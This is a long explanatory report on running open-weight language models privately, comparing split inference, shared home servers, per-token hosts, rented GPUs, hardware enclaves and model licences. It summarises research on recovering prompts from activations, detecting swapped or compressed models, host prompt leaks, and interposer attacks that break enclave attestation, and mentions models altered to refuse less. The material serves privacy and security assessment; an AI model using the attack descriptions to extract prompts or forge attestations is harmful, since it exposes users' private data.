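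These activations are small. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) gives 8 kilobytes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 kilobytes for one with 405 billion. Home broadband can easily carry that much, but the delay on each trip slows generation because each token must pass through every home before the next can start. If five homes share a model and each trip between them takes 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer spends 100 seconds in transit.

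A group can also split every layer and give each machine one piece of each layer. The machines must then exchange results after every layer, so Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US research centre, advises using this method only within a single machine. It would be impractical between machines in different homes.

Petals was an early system for sharing a model over the internet. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested it with simulated delays and then on 14 servers in Europe and North America (*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, 2023). Cunningham later split smaller models between a local graphics card and a rented data-centre card.

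| System and hardware | Model | Round-trip delay | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, three T4 cards | Llama 2 70B | Under 5 ms | 2.3 |
| Petals, three T4 cards | Llama 2 70B | 100 ms | 1.6 |
| Petals, 14 servers on two continents | BLOOM 176B | Varied | 0.8 |
| Cunningham, RTX 3090 and rented A100 | Mistral 7B | 78 ms | 8.3 |
| Cunningham, RTX 3090 and rented A100 | Mistral NeMo 12B | 79 ms | 8.0 |

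Cutting the connection speed to a tenth made no difference to how fast Petals ran Llama 2, but a longer network delay added about 0.2 seconds to every token. In Cunningham's test with Mistral 7B, the network took up 64% of the time. Guessing several tokens ahead saved some network trips, but raised the average speed only from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second. The route mattered more than the distance. The speed fell to 1.2 tokens a second when one cloud company sent all connections to its Texas machines through Virginia.

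Even so, Petals was an improvement in 2023, when a single computer fetching Llama 2 piece by piece from ordinary memory produced only 0.14 tokens a second. The case for linking homes is weaker now that one desktop can hold much larger models. Four 512-gigabyte Mac Studios in the same room, each running part of Kimi K3 in turn, could generate at most about nine tokens a second. If they were in four homes with 20 milliseconds of network delay between them, the limit would drop to about five.

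Current tools include exo, which links different kinds of consumer devices, and llama.cpp's remote mode, which sends part of the work to other machines. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a user who got 0.23 tokens a second from K3 on one workstation and planned to speed it up with the remote mode over a fast local network. That figure doesn't show how much the remote mode would help. When the machines are in different homes, both tools face the same delays as Petals. The severe llama.cpp flaw announced in November is in the remote mode, so a group using it should install the fixed version and keep the connection on a private network.

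Home computers also disconnect when someone restarts one or closes a laptop. Borzunov and colleagues simulated this with a small model. When 1% of transfers failed, a program that started over after each failure slowed from 17 tokens a second to 0.2, while Petals slowed from 11 to 3.4. Petals recovers because the user's computer keeps a copy of what it has sent and can pass it to another machine with the same layers. To benefit, a group of friends would need a spare copy of every layer, which would double the memory they have to buy.

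### What the other members can read

On a shared server, the administrator can read every prompt and save a copy without the other users noticing. A rule against logging still helps, because a thief or a later administrator cannot read old prompts that nobody kept, but users can't easily check that the administrator follows the rule.

In a split model, most machines receive activations, which are lists of numbers, instead of text. Prompts can sometimes be recovered from these numbers, though some designers have treated them as private. Mathematicians have proved that, under mild conditions, different prompts always produce different activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a method that searches for the tokens that would produce the observed numbers. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly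 at its most thorough setting, and an earlier program recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison test.

The method also works on longer and more personal text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from activations taken halfway through Llama 3 8B. The overlap between the recovered and original tokens scored 87 out of 100. In a shorter account of a family dispute, one of the mistakes was "boyfriend" for "friend", which would do little to protect the writer's privacy. The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, though it took seven times as long.

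Both methods use the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, showed that a peer in a Petals-style system may not need all the weights. Their attacker ran one part of the model, sent in known prompts and learned which activations went with which tokens. With unlimited test prompts, the attacker usually recovered more than 90% of the tokens in other people's prompts. With few test prompts, the attacker recovered more than half from the early layers but as little as 11% from the last. They estimated that the queries for the cheapest version would cost about four cents at the prices of the time.

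The largest model in those tests had 3.8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for a model the size of K3. Luo and colleagues expect the attack to work on larger models because they saw the same patterns in the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Some newer models also keep a fixed-size record of the conversation, as K3 does in most of its layers, and each peer would hold the part for the layers it runs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested how much an attacker could learn from such a record in a model called Granite. Using a random 0.149% of the numbers in the record, the attack correctly identified a private condition the user had mentioned 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing.

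Splitting a model across several people's machines makes casual snooping harder, because a peer has to run an attack instead of opening a log. But it also gives more people the chance to snoop. If the model runs on five machines in five homes, including the user's, each of the other four owners receives data from which they might recover the prompt.

### Whether a peer runs the right model

A peer can also return wrong results that look normal. Among strangers, someone may run a cheaper model and keep the difference. Among friends, it is more likely that someone ran short of memory and installed a 2-bit version of the model without telling anyone.

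Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, propose a check that works in three steps.

1. As the server writes an answer, it takes the 128 largest numbers in the final layer's activations after every 32 tokens. It condenses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes, so a 2,000-token answer needs about 16 kilobytes.
2. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the answer, just as reading a prompt is.
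3. The checker compares the two sets of numbers and allows for small differences, since different GPUs round differently. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least.

In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. A purely cryptographic proof would not require running the model a second time, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one older such method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

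TOPLOC's main drawback is that the checker needs the whole model, which is a problem for a group that formed because nobody could run it alone. Occasional checks may still be possible, since a check needs roughly one pass through the model, and a disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second could feed all 1.56 terabytes of K3 through a home computer in about five minutes. The checker also needs the prompt, so users who want privacy would have to check their own answers. If the model is split across machines, a mismatch would not show whose machine was at fault, because the fingerprint comes from the final layer.

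A newer method, described in *DiFR* (2025), may need less text. One version compares activations and can detect small quantisation errors from a single token. Another compares only the tokens the model chose and needs 5,000 to 10,000 of them.

If the server's operator won't cooperate, users can compare the server's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such test, with about ten answers per prompt, had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a simple text classifier could perfectly separate a 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B from the original, but did no better than chance on the 8B model. A group could use such a test to catch a bad installation, but one clean result would be only weak evidence that the model is unaltered.

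### Defences for a split model

The most obvious defence is to add noise to the activations before they leave the user's machine. In Luo and colleagues' test, this cut recovery from at least 94% to 7% or less, but it also reduced the model's answers to the word "The" repeated over and over. Dong and colleagues found a level of noise that badly damaged the model's general-knowledge score yet left recovery almost unchanged. Running the model at 4 bits barely hindered their attack, so a group gains little privacy by compressing its model.

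Ordinary encryption between the homes keeps outsiders from reading the activations, but each peer has to decrypt them to do its share of the work. Methods that compute on encrypted data would remove that need, but they can be very slow. Luo and colleagues report that one took about 14 minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost five days.

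Users can also run the first and last layers themselves, so that no one else receives the prompt or the answer as text. Running the last layers locally matters because activations near the end of the model reveal the answer. Cunningham found that a simple attack recovered 59% of tokens when the user's machine ran the first two layers and 35% when it ran the first eight. Each extra layer added about 3 milliseconds per token.

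Dong and colleagues recovered long prompts from the middle of a model, so running a few more layers at home will not stop a determined peer. The test that made this defence look promising used only 221 tokens and assumed that the attacker lacked the weights of the user's layers, which anyone can download for an open model.

Cunningham suggests retraining the user's own layers so they no longer match the public ones, which may help somewhat. When Dong and colleagues attacked altered versions of a model they knew, their search method scored below 45 out of 100. But a separate program they trained to translate activations back into text scored about 82 on prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens, without access to the target's weights.

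For now, people who split a model across their machines have to trust each other about as much as they would trust the administrator of a shared server. It is still worthwhile for each member to keep the first and last layers on their own machine, since this prevents accidental reading and takes little effort. For anything a member needs to keep from the others, a small model that runs entirely on that member's own machine is safer.

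### Five friends and one server

Suppose five friends want a private model and decide against splitting it across computers in their homes. They buy a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio for $22,299 and run GLM-5 on it at 4 bits. One of them, the host, keeps it in a spare room.

Each of the five friends pays $4,460 for the machine, or $892 a year if it lasts five years. Running it constantly would add at most $158 a year each for electricity. The light user described earlier would pay Moonshot AI about $330 a year for a stronger model, so a friend who uses the server that little pays roughly three times as much for privacy. Renting the $14,000-a-month server would cost each friend $2,800 a month, which explains why sllm needed hundreds of members.

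One person using the machine alone might get 25 tokens a second, but sharing it slows each person down. The older M3 Ultra machine gave each of eight simultaneous requests 5.5 tokens a second. The new one should be about 50% faster, so five friends using it at once could expect at least eight tokens a second each. That is bearable for chat but slow for a model that reasons at length before answering. Long documents are worse, since the older machine took more than two minutes to read 16,000 tokens.

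A friend who runs a coding agent can slow everyone down, and the machine could not keep up with five full-time programmers. If each sent 4 million tokens a day, like the programmer in the earlier example, the older machine would need about 46 hours to read one day's input at that speed. The friends could agree to run agents only overnight, or limit how many requests each person can have open at once. Friends in different time zones would get more use out of the same machine.

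**A member who leaves.** Suppose one of the five friends moves abroad after two years and wants to be paid out. If the group writes the machine off evenly over five years, that share is worth $2,676, and each of the other four owes $669. But if memory prices have fallen by then, as some forecasters expect, the four could buy a similar machine for less and will resent the formula. It is easier to agree on a rule before buying, such as paying the leaver a fifth of the machine's second-hand price at the time. The group also has to cancel the leaver's key and delete any saved chats. If the host leaves, the other four need a new place for the machine and someone else to run it.

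Suppose one friend uses the model to write threatening messages to a former partner. No provider will flag the conversation. If the group keeps no records and everyone uses the same key, the other four may never find out who did it. The host is in the most awkward position, because the machine is in their home and the law may impose duties on whoever runs it.

A group sharing a server could give each member a separate API key and log only the time and token count of each request. That would settle most arguments about who is slowing the server down. The logs might also narrow down who used the model on a particular night, but not what they asked. To learn that, the group would have to save the prompts and have someone read them, which would recreate the monitoring it wanted to avoid, without trained reviewers or a way to appeal.

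The simplest arrangement gives only the host the administrator's password, which lets one person read everything. If all five friends have the password, all five can read everything. Alternatively, the host could keep the machine while another member holds the password and manages it remotely. This prevents the host from simply logging in to read prompts and the other member from taking the disk. But the password holder can still read prompts, and a skilled host with physical access to the machine may find a way around the password. Another drawback is that if the disk is encrypted and the power fails while the password holder is on holiday, nobody can use the model.

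The five friends sharing the machine are no longer subject to the provider's automatic filters, staff review or routine reports to the police, but the friend who hosts it can read their prompts, even if that person never does. A novelist who feared that a filter would mistake a murder scene for a real plan is probably better off. A member who wants to ask about leaving a spouse who is the host's best friend may have more to fear from the host than from OpenAI.

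## Renting from open-weight hosts and cloud GPU providers

A commercial host is unlikely to know a user's spouse or employer, as a friend with a server might. Renting also means the user doesn't have to buy hardware. The user can pay a host per token, rent a GPU and install the model on it, or choose a host that runs the model inside a hardware enclave.

### Paying by the token

Hosts that charge per token are the easiest replacement for a provider. The user opens an account, picks an open-weight model and sends prompts much as before. The table compares four hosts, using Together AI's *Zero data retention*, Fireworks AI's *Data handling*, DeepInfra's October terms (2026) and Featherless' *Privacy and Logging* (2026). The bans come from the hosts' terms of service, including Featherless' *Terms of Service* (2024) and a clause from Fireworks AI quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*.

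| Host | Prompts and answers | What it still keeps | Some uses it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Does not store them, by default, for new organisations | Token counts, times, model names, account details, uploaded files | Encouraging crime; pornography; libel; sending it medical or financial information |
| Fireworks AI | Does not store them for open models | Token counts; batch jobs; conversations sent through one of its interfaces, for up to 30 days | Fraud; promoting violence; anything it considers "harmful or objectionable" |
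| DeepInfra | Does not store them for models it hosts itself | Request counts, times and billing data; records it needs for legal reasons or to deal with abuse | Illegal or deceptive purposes; impersonation; sharing an account; use in weapons systems or medical devices |
| Featherless | Does not store them | Email address, payment details, token counts | Breaking the law; scraping data from the service; presenting output as human-written |

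These terms exclude some of the people with the best reasons to leave a provider. Together AI forbids customers from sending it medical or financial information "of any nature", and accepts no duty of confidentiality unless both sides agree to one in writing. Without a separate agreement, a doctor who pasted in a patient's notes would break the contract, and a lawyer would have no promise of confidentiality to show a client. DeepInfra's ordinary terms include a duty of confidentiality that lasts for three years after the contract ends.

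Together AI's ban on obscene material could cover a sex scene in a novel, and Fireworks AI decides at its own discretion what is objectionable. Featherless has no list of forbidden subjects, and its website advertises role-play models and models that others have altered to refuse less. But a novelist who published generated passages as entirely human work would break its terms, and Featherless can close an account at any time for any reason.

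Hosts disclose less than OpenAI does about how they look for abuse. Together AI reserves the right to monitor customers' use for breaches of its terms, but does not say whether it uses software to scan prompts. A host that promises not to store prompts could still scan them, as could a provider.

Paying by card also links the account to a real person. DeepInfra collects a name, an email address and an IP address, and takes payment through the card processor Stripe. Its customers must also confirm that they are not in a country under comprehensive US sanctions. Featherless collects an email address and payment details.

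Where a host processes data affects which courts can demand records. DeepInfra may process data in the United States wherever the customer lives. Together AI offers European regions to business customers that rent dedicated machines, but this does not help someone in Berlin with a personal account.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Each company defines zero data retention for itself, so the exceptions it makes matter as much as the promise. LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice assistants, acknowledges that zero data retention is "not a certification or a standard test".

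**Optional features.** Fireworks AI stores conversations sent through its Responses API unless the user turns storage off. It often deletes them within about an hour but can keep them for 30 days. Batch jobs also need storage because the host must hold the files until it processes them. A user who has read only the headline promise could miss either exception.

DeepInfra can keep records to meet legal requirements or to detect and investigate fraud, security incidents and abuse. It sets no time limit for these records, although it promises to delete material kept for customer support within 30 days of solving the problem. In an earlier version of its *Data privacy* page, DeepInfra reserved the right to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. The October terms override that page but could still permit logging in security cases.

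Many hosts cache recent prompts in memory so they don't have to process the same opening text twice. Fireworks AI may hold such text for several minutes, and OpenRouter does not count this caching as retention. The text normally disappears soon, but a cache shared between customers can leak information because a prompt gets a faster response if someone else has just sent the same opening text. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University used these time differences to detect caches shared across users at seven companies, including OpenAI. An attacker has to guess the opening of a prompt, so the method is better suited to checking whether someone sent a particular text than to discovering what they wrote.

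Some hosts also resell closed models, and the developers of those models may monitor prompts. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, tells customers that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on prompts they send to its models. DeepInfra's promise covers only the models it runs itself. Someone leaving a provider to avoid monitoring therefore has to check which company runs each model.

Defaults can change too. According to a July 2026 copy of its documentation, Together AI stored prompts by default and used them to improve its products. New organisations now start with storage off, but those that joined earlier may need to check their setting. Switching storage off does not delete what Together AI has already saved.

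### Going through a router

OpenRouter gives customers one account for many hosts and passes each request to one of them. This makes it easy to switch hosts, but two companies handle every prompt.

OpenRouter itself does not normally store prompts unless the customer allows it. Customers who let it use their text to improve the product get a 1% discount. OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject and stores the results without the customer's identity. It keeps activity logs of token counts and response times, which it does not delete on request.

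A customer can tell OpenRouter to use only hosts with zero data retention. According to OpenRouter, prompts from personal accounts with this setting can still go to hosts in a category called Safety Retention unless the customer also selects a stricter setting. Hosts in this category can keep any prompt, flagged or not, to prevent abuse. Google joined the category in October 2026 and may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag them. Open-weight models running on Google's cloud can fall under the same category.

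OpenRouter also announced that it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material from 27 October 2026, including requests with zero retention. It may keep flagged content for human review and report it to NCMEC, the US clearing house that also receives OpenAI's reports. This screening is much narrower than OpenAI's monitoring, which also covers violence and other dangers, but it means that requests to open-weight models may still be screened. Two months earlier, OpenRouter had raised its minimum age from 13 to 18, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

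### Testing whether hosts keep prompts

Users cannot verify whether a host has deleted their prompts. An auditor can inspect the host's procedures but cannot check every server every day.

The security company Dragos found a way to catch some of the hosts that break their promises. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried to log in with the credentials, Dragos could tell which prompt they came from and therefore which service had received it.

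At least three hosts showed signs of a leak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, reports that the tests ran from July to November and dates the earliest breach to mid-July. The exposed prompts included some that the hosts should never have stored. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) adds that some prompts had reached third parties.

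On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosts and removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). Some of these removals were precautions. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and said the tests had found no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the three hosts, so people who used them directly could not learn from OpenRouter that their prompts were at risk.

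A triggered trap is strong evidence that someone read the prompt, but an untriggered trap doesn't show that the prompt stayed private. A host could store every prompt for years without anyone trying the credentials, and a thief looking for trade secrets might ignore them. More than three hosts could therefore be leaking prompts. OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular testing, and hosts that lost the label must pass a check to get it back.

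Customers who discover a breach may recover very little. DeepInfra limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous six months, which is $120 for someone who spends $20 a month. Featherless accepts no liability for any loss. Courts may not uphold every such clause, but few users would sue over one leaked conversation.

### Testing whether hosts run the advertised model

A host can save money by running a more heavily compressed model than its customers expect. Some hosts disclose the compression. Together AI, for example, labels a version of GLM 5.1 "FP4", a 4-bit format. When a host does not state the precision, customers have to compare its answers with those of a trusted copy to check for this.

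In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to each endpoint and to their own copy of Meta's weights. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers therefore used a statistical test to compare whole sets of answers, and 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from the original by more than chance would explain. Such tests miss some changes, so the real number may have been higher.

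A host can fail a test without cheating. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics at a range of hosts. Several scored about 93%, Microsoft's cloud scored 80%, and a company that sells its own compressed models scored 37%. Microsoft was using outdated software that ignored the customer's setting for how long the model should reason.

Mistakes like Microsoft's matter most when a model uses tools, because one badly formatted instruction can stop an agent. In autumn 2025, Moonshot AI tested outside hosts of its Kimi K2 model and found that some produced many malformed tool requests, while its own service produced none. Moonshot AI competes with those hosts, but it published the test so that others could repeat it. In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced a scheme called Exacto to deal with differences between hosts, and in March 2026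 it made routing by quality the default.

These results are too old to show which hosts are reliable now, but they do show that a model's name is a weak guarantee of its quality. A programmer could keep twenty past tasks with known answers and rerun them whenever results seem to get worse. The host's contract may be an obstacle, since Together AI forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking". That clause is probably aimed at rivals, but it might also cover customers who publish their results.

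### Renting the machine itself

On a rented GPU, the user chooses the model, its precision and the logging settings. No host's filter scans the prompts, and the user can check the weights against the developer's files. The cloud company still controls the systems the user's software runs on.

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. The program that runs them, called a hypervisor, can normally pause one and copy its memory. That copy would contain any prompt the model was processing and the key to any encrypted disk in use. Encrypting the disk therefore protects against someone who removes it from the server, but not against the company that runs the hypervisor.

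A customer can instead rent a whole physical server, which removes the hypervisor. But most servers contain a small management computer that lets the company restart the machine or load other software, and the company's technicians can reach the hardware. Large cloud companies have little reason to spy on a paying customer and could lose a lot of business if they did. The risk is greater on marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where individuals can rent out their own machines, because the owner may be an unsupervised hobbyist.

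Even without looking inside a rented server, the cloud company can see the account, the payment, the IP addresses that connect to the server and the amount of data they exchange. It usually asks for a payment card and often for a phone number. Many large companies also restrict new accounts to small machines until the customer requests more, which can involve explaining the project to staff. Some governments have proposed formal identity checks for cloud customers.

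The user also takes over the host's security work, including changing any Ollama settings that expose the server to the internet. Rented disks can remain after the project ends, with old chats still on them until the user deletes the data.

### What renting a GPU costs

Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally* gives a median price of $4.29 an hour for one H200 chip in September 2026, and $3 at the cheapest company with chips in stock. The released version of Kimi K3 needs sixteen H200s.

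| Rented machine | Per hour | Running all month |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H200s at the median price | $68.64 | About $50,100 |
| Sixteen H200s at the cheapest price | $48 | About $35,000 |
| Eight H200s at the median price, for the 861-gigabyte K3 | $34.32 | About $25,000 |
| One H200 at the median price, for a small model | $4.29 | About $3,100 |

After about sixteen months, continuous rental at the median price would cost more than buying a pair of eight-GPU servers for about $740,000. This includes electricity for the purchased servers but not cooling or upkeep. One month's rent would cover the monthly K3.1 Pro bills of about 92 people who each use $18 of tokens a day, like the programmer in the earlier example.

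Stopping the machine between sessions saves money, but the model then has to load again. Downloading K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 21 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and adds $24 to the bill. At one gigabit per second, it takes three and a half hours and costs $238. Cloud companies charge extra to store the files between sessions, but this avoids repeated downloads.

Short rentals make more sense for occasional work. A lawyer who wants to compare the 861-gigabyte K3 with a smaller model could rent eight H200s for three hours for about $103, plus loading time. A company could also rent a machine for a weekend to process a large archive. For daily chat, renting one H200 to run a small model eight hours a day, 22 days a month, would cost about $755 a month. In less than nine months, the total would reach the price of a new RTX 5090.

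### How a hardware enclave hides a prompt

Maple and Tinfoil run open-weight models inside hardware enclaves, an approach called confidential computing. The processor encrypts the enclave's data in ordinary memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it, so the company can operate the server without seeing the prompts. Chutes sells confidential computing alongside its ordinary hosting.

Lee, who has no financial connection to Maple, recommended it in November 2026 to people who find self-hosting too expensive or difficult. Maple offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and several smaller models. It has a free plan, and for $20 a month it adds a desktop program and access for other software. For security research, Lee recommends Maple's version of DeepSeek, which doesn't have the trained refusals on security work.

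Attestation gives the user evidence that an enclave is real, which is needed because a host could falsely describe an ordinary server as an enclave.

1. The host publishes the program that will run in the enclave. Anyone can calculate its measurement, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor measures the software that it has actually loaded.
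3. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and releases the public one.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and ties the public key to this enclave. Intel or AMD vouches for the signing key, and Nvidia does the same for a separate report from the GPU.
5. The user's app checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the published one. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the public key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

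Tinfoil's app makes these checks automatically, and Tinfoil records the measurement of each new version in a public log. If the host secretly switched to a program that saved prompts, the measurement would change and the app would not connect. A host can also include the model's weights in the measurement, which gives much stronger evidence of the model's identity than comparing answers does.

A matching measurement proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Someone competent has to read the published code, and even careful readers miss flaws. On a website, the host also supplies the page that performs the check, so a dishonest host could send one user a page that skips it. This would be harder to hide in an installed app with public code.

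In 2024, researchers from Phala, a company that sells enclave services, found that enclaves slowed most typical requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100-generation chips. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU. Larger models spend more time calculating for each piece of data they move, so a model with 70 billion parameters barely slowed. K3 is forty times that size and has to run on several GPUs that exchange data, so these tests don't show how much an enclave would slow it.

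### What an enclave host can still see

The host still knows the account, the payment method, the IP address and the time of each request. It can usually see which model the user chose and roughly how long the messages are, and it needs to measure use for billing. Most people who pay by card will not be anonymous, but Maple accepts Bitcoin, which Lee thinks allows anonymous use by people who make no mistakes.

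Chatbots send answers in small pieces as they write them. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece, so anyone watching the network can learn something about the conversation. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers trained a program to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from size and timing alone. For many of the 28 models tested, it scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random padding to their answers. Answers sent from an enclave leak the same information unless the host adds padding too.

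Text also leaves the enclave when the model searches the web, which the model did several times in Lee's first example on Maple. Maple's desktop program can read files and run commands on the user's computer, so Lee advises running it in an isolated virtual machine.

A host that cannot read prompts cannot notice threats in them. It can ban an account for sending an unusual number of requests or not paying, but it cannot do the kind of human review that led Anthropic to report the threats in Florida and South Korea.

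### Attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, three groups of researchers each broke enclaves using a cheap interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation |

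SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave systems, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. TEE.fail matters most for language models because it works on DDR5 memory, which modern AI servers use.

TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted text is identical. An attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise these repeats and gradually work out what the processor is doing. The researchers used this to extract an Intel processor's secret attestation key.

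With that key, an attacker can forge reports. An ordinary server could present a valid signature and the right measurement, so the user's app would connect to it, and the server could save every prompt. The GPU's report did not prove which computer the GPU was attached to, so the attacker could also use a genuine GPU report from another machine.

All three attacks require someone to open the server and fit the board. A remote hacker or another customer of the same cloud company cannot do this, but the host, the data centre or a technician working with either of them could. WireTap and TEE.fail also need administrator control of the machine's software. A dishonest host could extract a key from one machine in a workshop and use it to vouch for its working servers, without tampering with them, until the manufacturer cancelled the key.

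Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not design their enclaves to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. That position is reasonable for a bank that mainly worries about hackers, but it is hard to reconcile with advertising that tells customers they need not trust the machine's operator. Lee's assurance that Maple "can't spy on your conversations" is therefore too strong if the operator is willing to attack its own hardware. No public evidence shows that Maple or Tinfoil has done so, and a host whose whole business is privacy would take a large risk by doing so.

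### Choosing whom to trust

| Option | What it removes | What it moves, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| A host that charges per token | The original provider's monitoring, bans and police referrals | The power to read, store or leak prompts, to the host and any router or subcontractor |
| A rented GPU | A host's filters and logs, and doubt about which model is running | Control of the underlying machine, to the cloud company; everyday security, to the user |
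| An enclave host | Routine reading by staff, and much of the risk from hackers | The ability to attack the hardware, to whoever holds it; account and payment records, to the host |

A programmer who left a provider because of refusals and whose code contains no secrets can use almost any host, and should care more about price and whether the model works properly. A novelist who fears a mistaken police report is probably also better off with an ordinary host than with ChatGPT, if the host's terms allow the book's subject matter.

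An enclave host offers the best protection of the three for a lawyer who cannot run a good enough model in the office. The lawyer still needs a written duty of confidentiality, because a client's name can appear in a support email or a web search, which the enclave does not protect. Hiding the text is not enough for a journalist whose source would be in danger if anyone learned that a conversation had taken place. Any of these companies may receive a warrant, and even an enclave host can hand over records of when the journalist's account was active.

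## Licences and laws that govern running open weights

A person who self-hosts a model must follow the licence that comes with the weights instead of a provider's terms of service. As of December 2026, a private person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom may download, run and modify nearly every popular open-weight model, and may usually share copies. Most legal duties begin when that person uses the model for work, publishes other people's data or offers the model to strangers.

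### What the licences allow

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the files, as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 grants much the same rights and adds a licence to the contributors' patents, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work. People who share a changed version under Apache 2.0 also have to mark the files they changed. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models have mostly used one of these two licences, according to the blog article *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0.

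Meta's licence for Llama 4 bans uses including crime, weapons development, practising medicine or law without a licence, and removing the model's safety measures. Meta also withholds the licence from people who live in the EU, so a hobbyist in Paris has no permission to run Llama 4 at home. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also listed banned uses, but Google dropped the list when it moved to the Apache 2.0 licence.

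Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 grants rights almost as broad as MIT's. It requires users to obey the law but doesn't list banned uses. Its main restriction applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which give outsiders access to the model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Such a business needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. K3.1 Pro has the same threshold.

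| Licence | May a private person run and modify the model? | Conditions on sharing copies | Limits on business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Include the notice | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Include the licence and mark changed files | None |
| Llama 4 | Yes, outside the EU, but not to remove safety measures | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Banned uses; separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
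| Kimi K3 | Yes | Include the notice | Separate agreement for larger model-serving businesses; products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |

The $20 million threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. For private users, the clause will mainly affect the choice of hosts. When the weights came out in July, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reported seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot AI's own price.

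Some Chinese developers are adding restrictions. Kimi K2's 2025 licence was the MIT text plus a clause about displaying the model's name, and Willison notes that K3's licence no longer uses the name "modified MIT". MiniMax bans commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Stricter terms for a new model don't normally affect people who already have an older one under its original licence.

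### What a developer can do about a breach

A user who breaks a licence's conditions may infringe the developer's copyright. A US appeals court accepted this argument for open source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because US law requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law and prove that the user agreed to the terms. Meta makes people accept its licence before downloading, which is good evidence of agreement, and stronger than a licence file that the user may never have opened.

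Llama 4's licence lets Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. K3's licence has no termination clause, so a court would have to decide whether a breach ends the permission.

A developer can't enforce its licence if it doesn't know about the breach. Google's terms for Gemma 3 reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot disable a copy on somebody's disk. Developers are more likely to discover a breach when someone posts altered weights, sells a product or complains about a former employer. In March 2026, for example, a software developer found the name of one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models in data from the coding tool Cursor. People asked whether Cursor was breaking the licence, until Moonshot AI said Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks AI.

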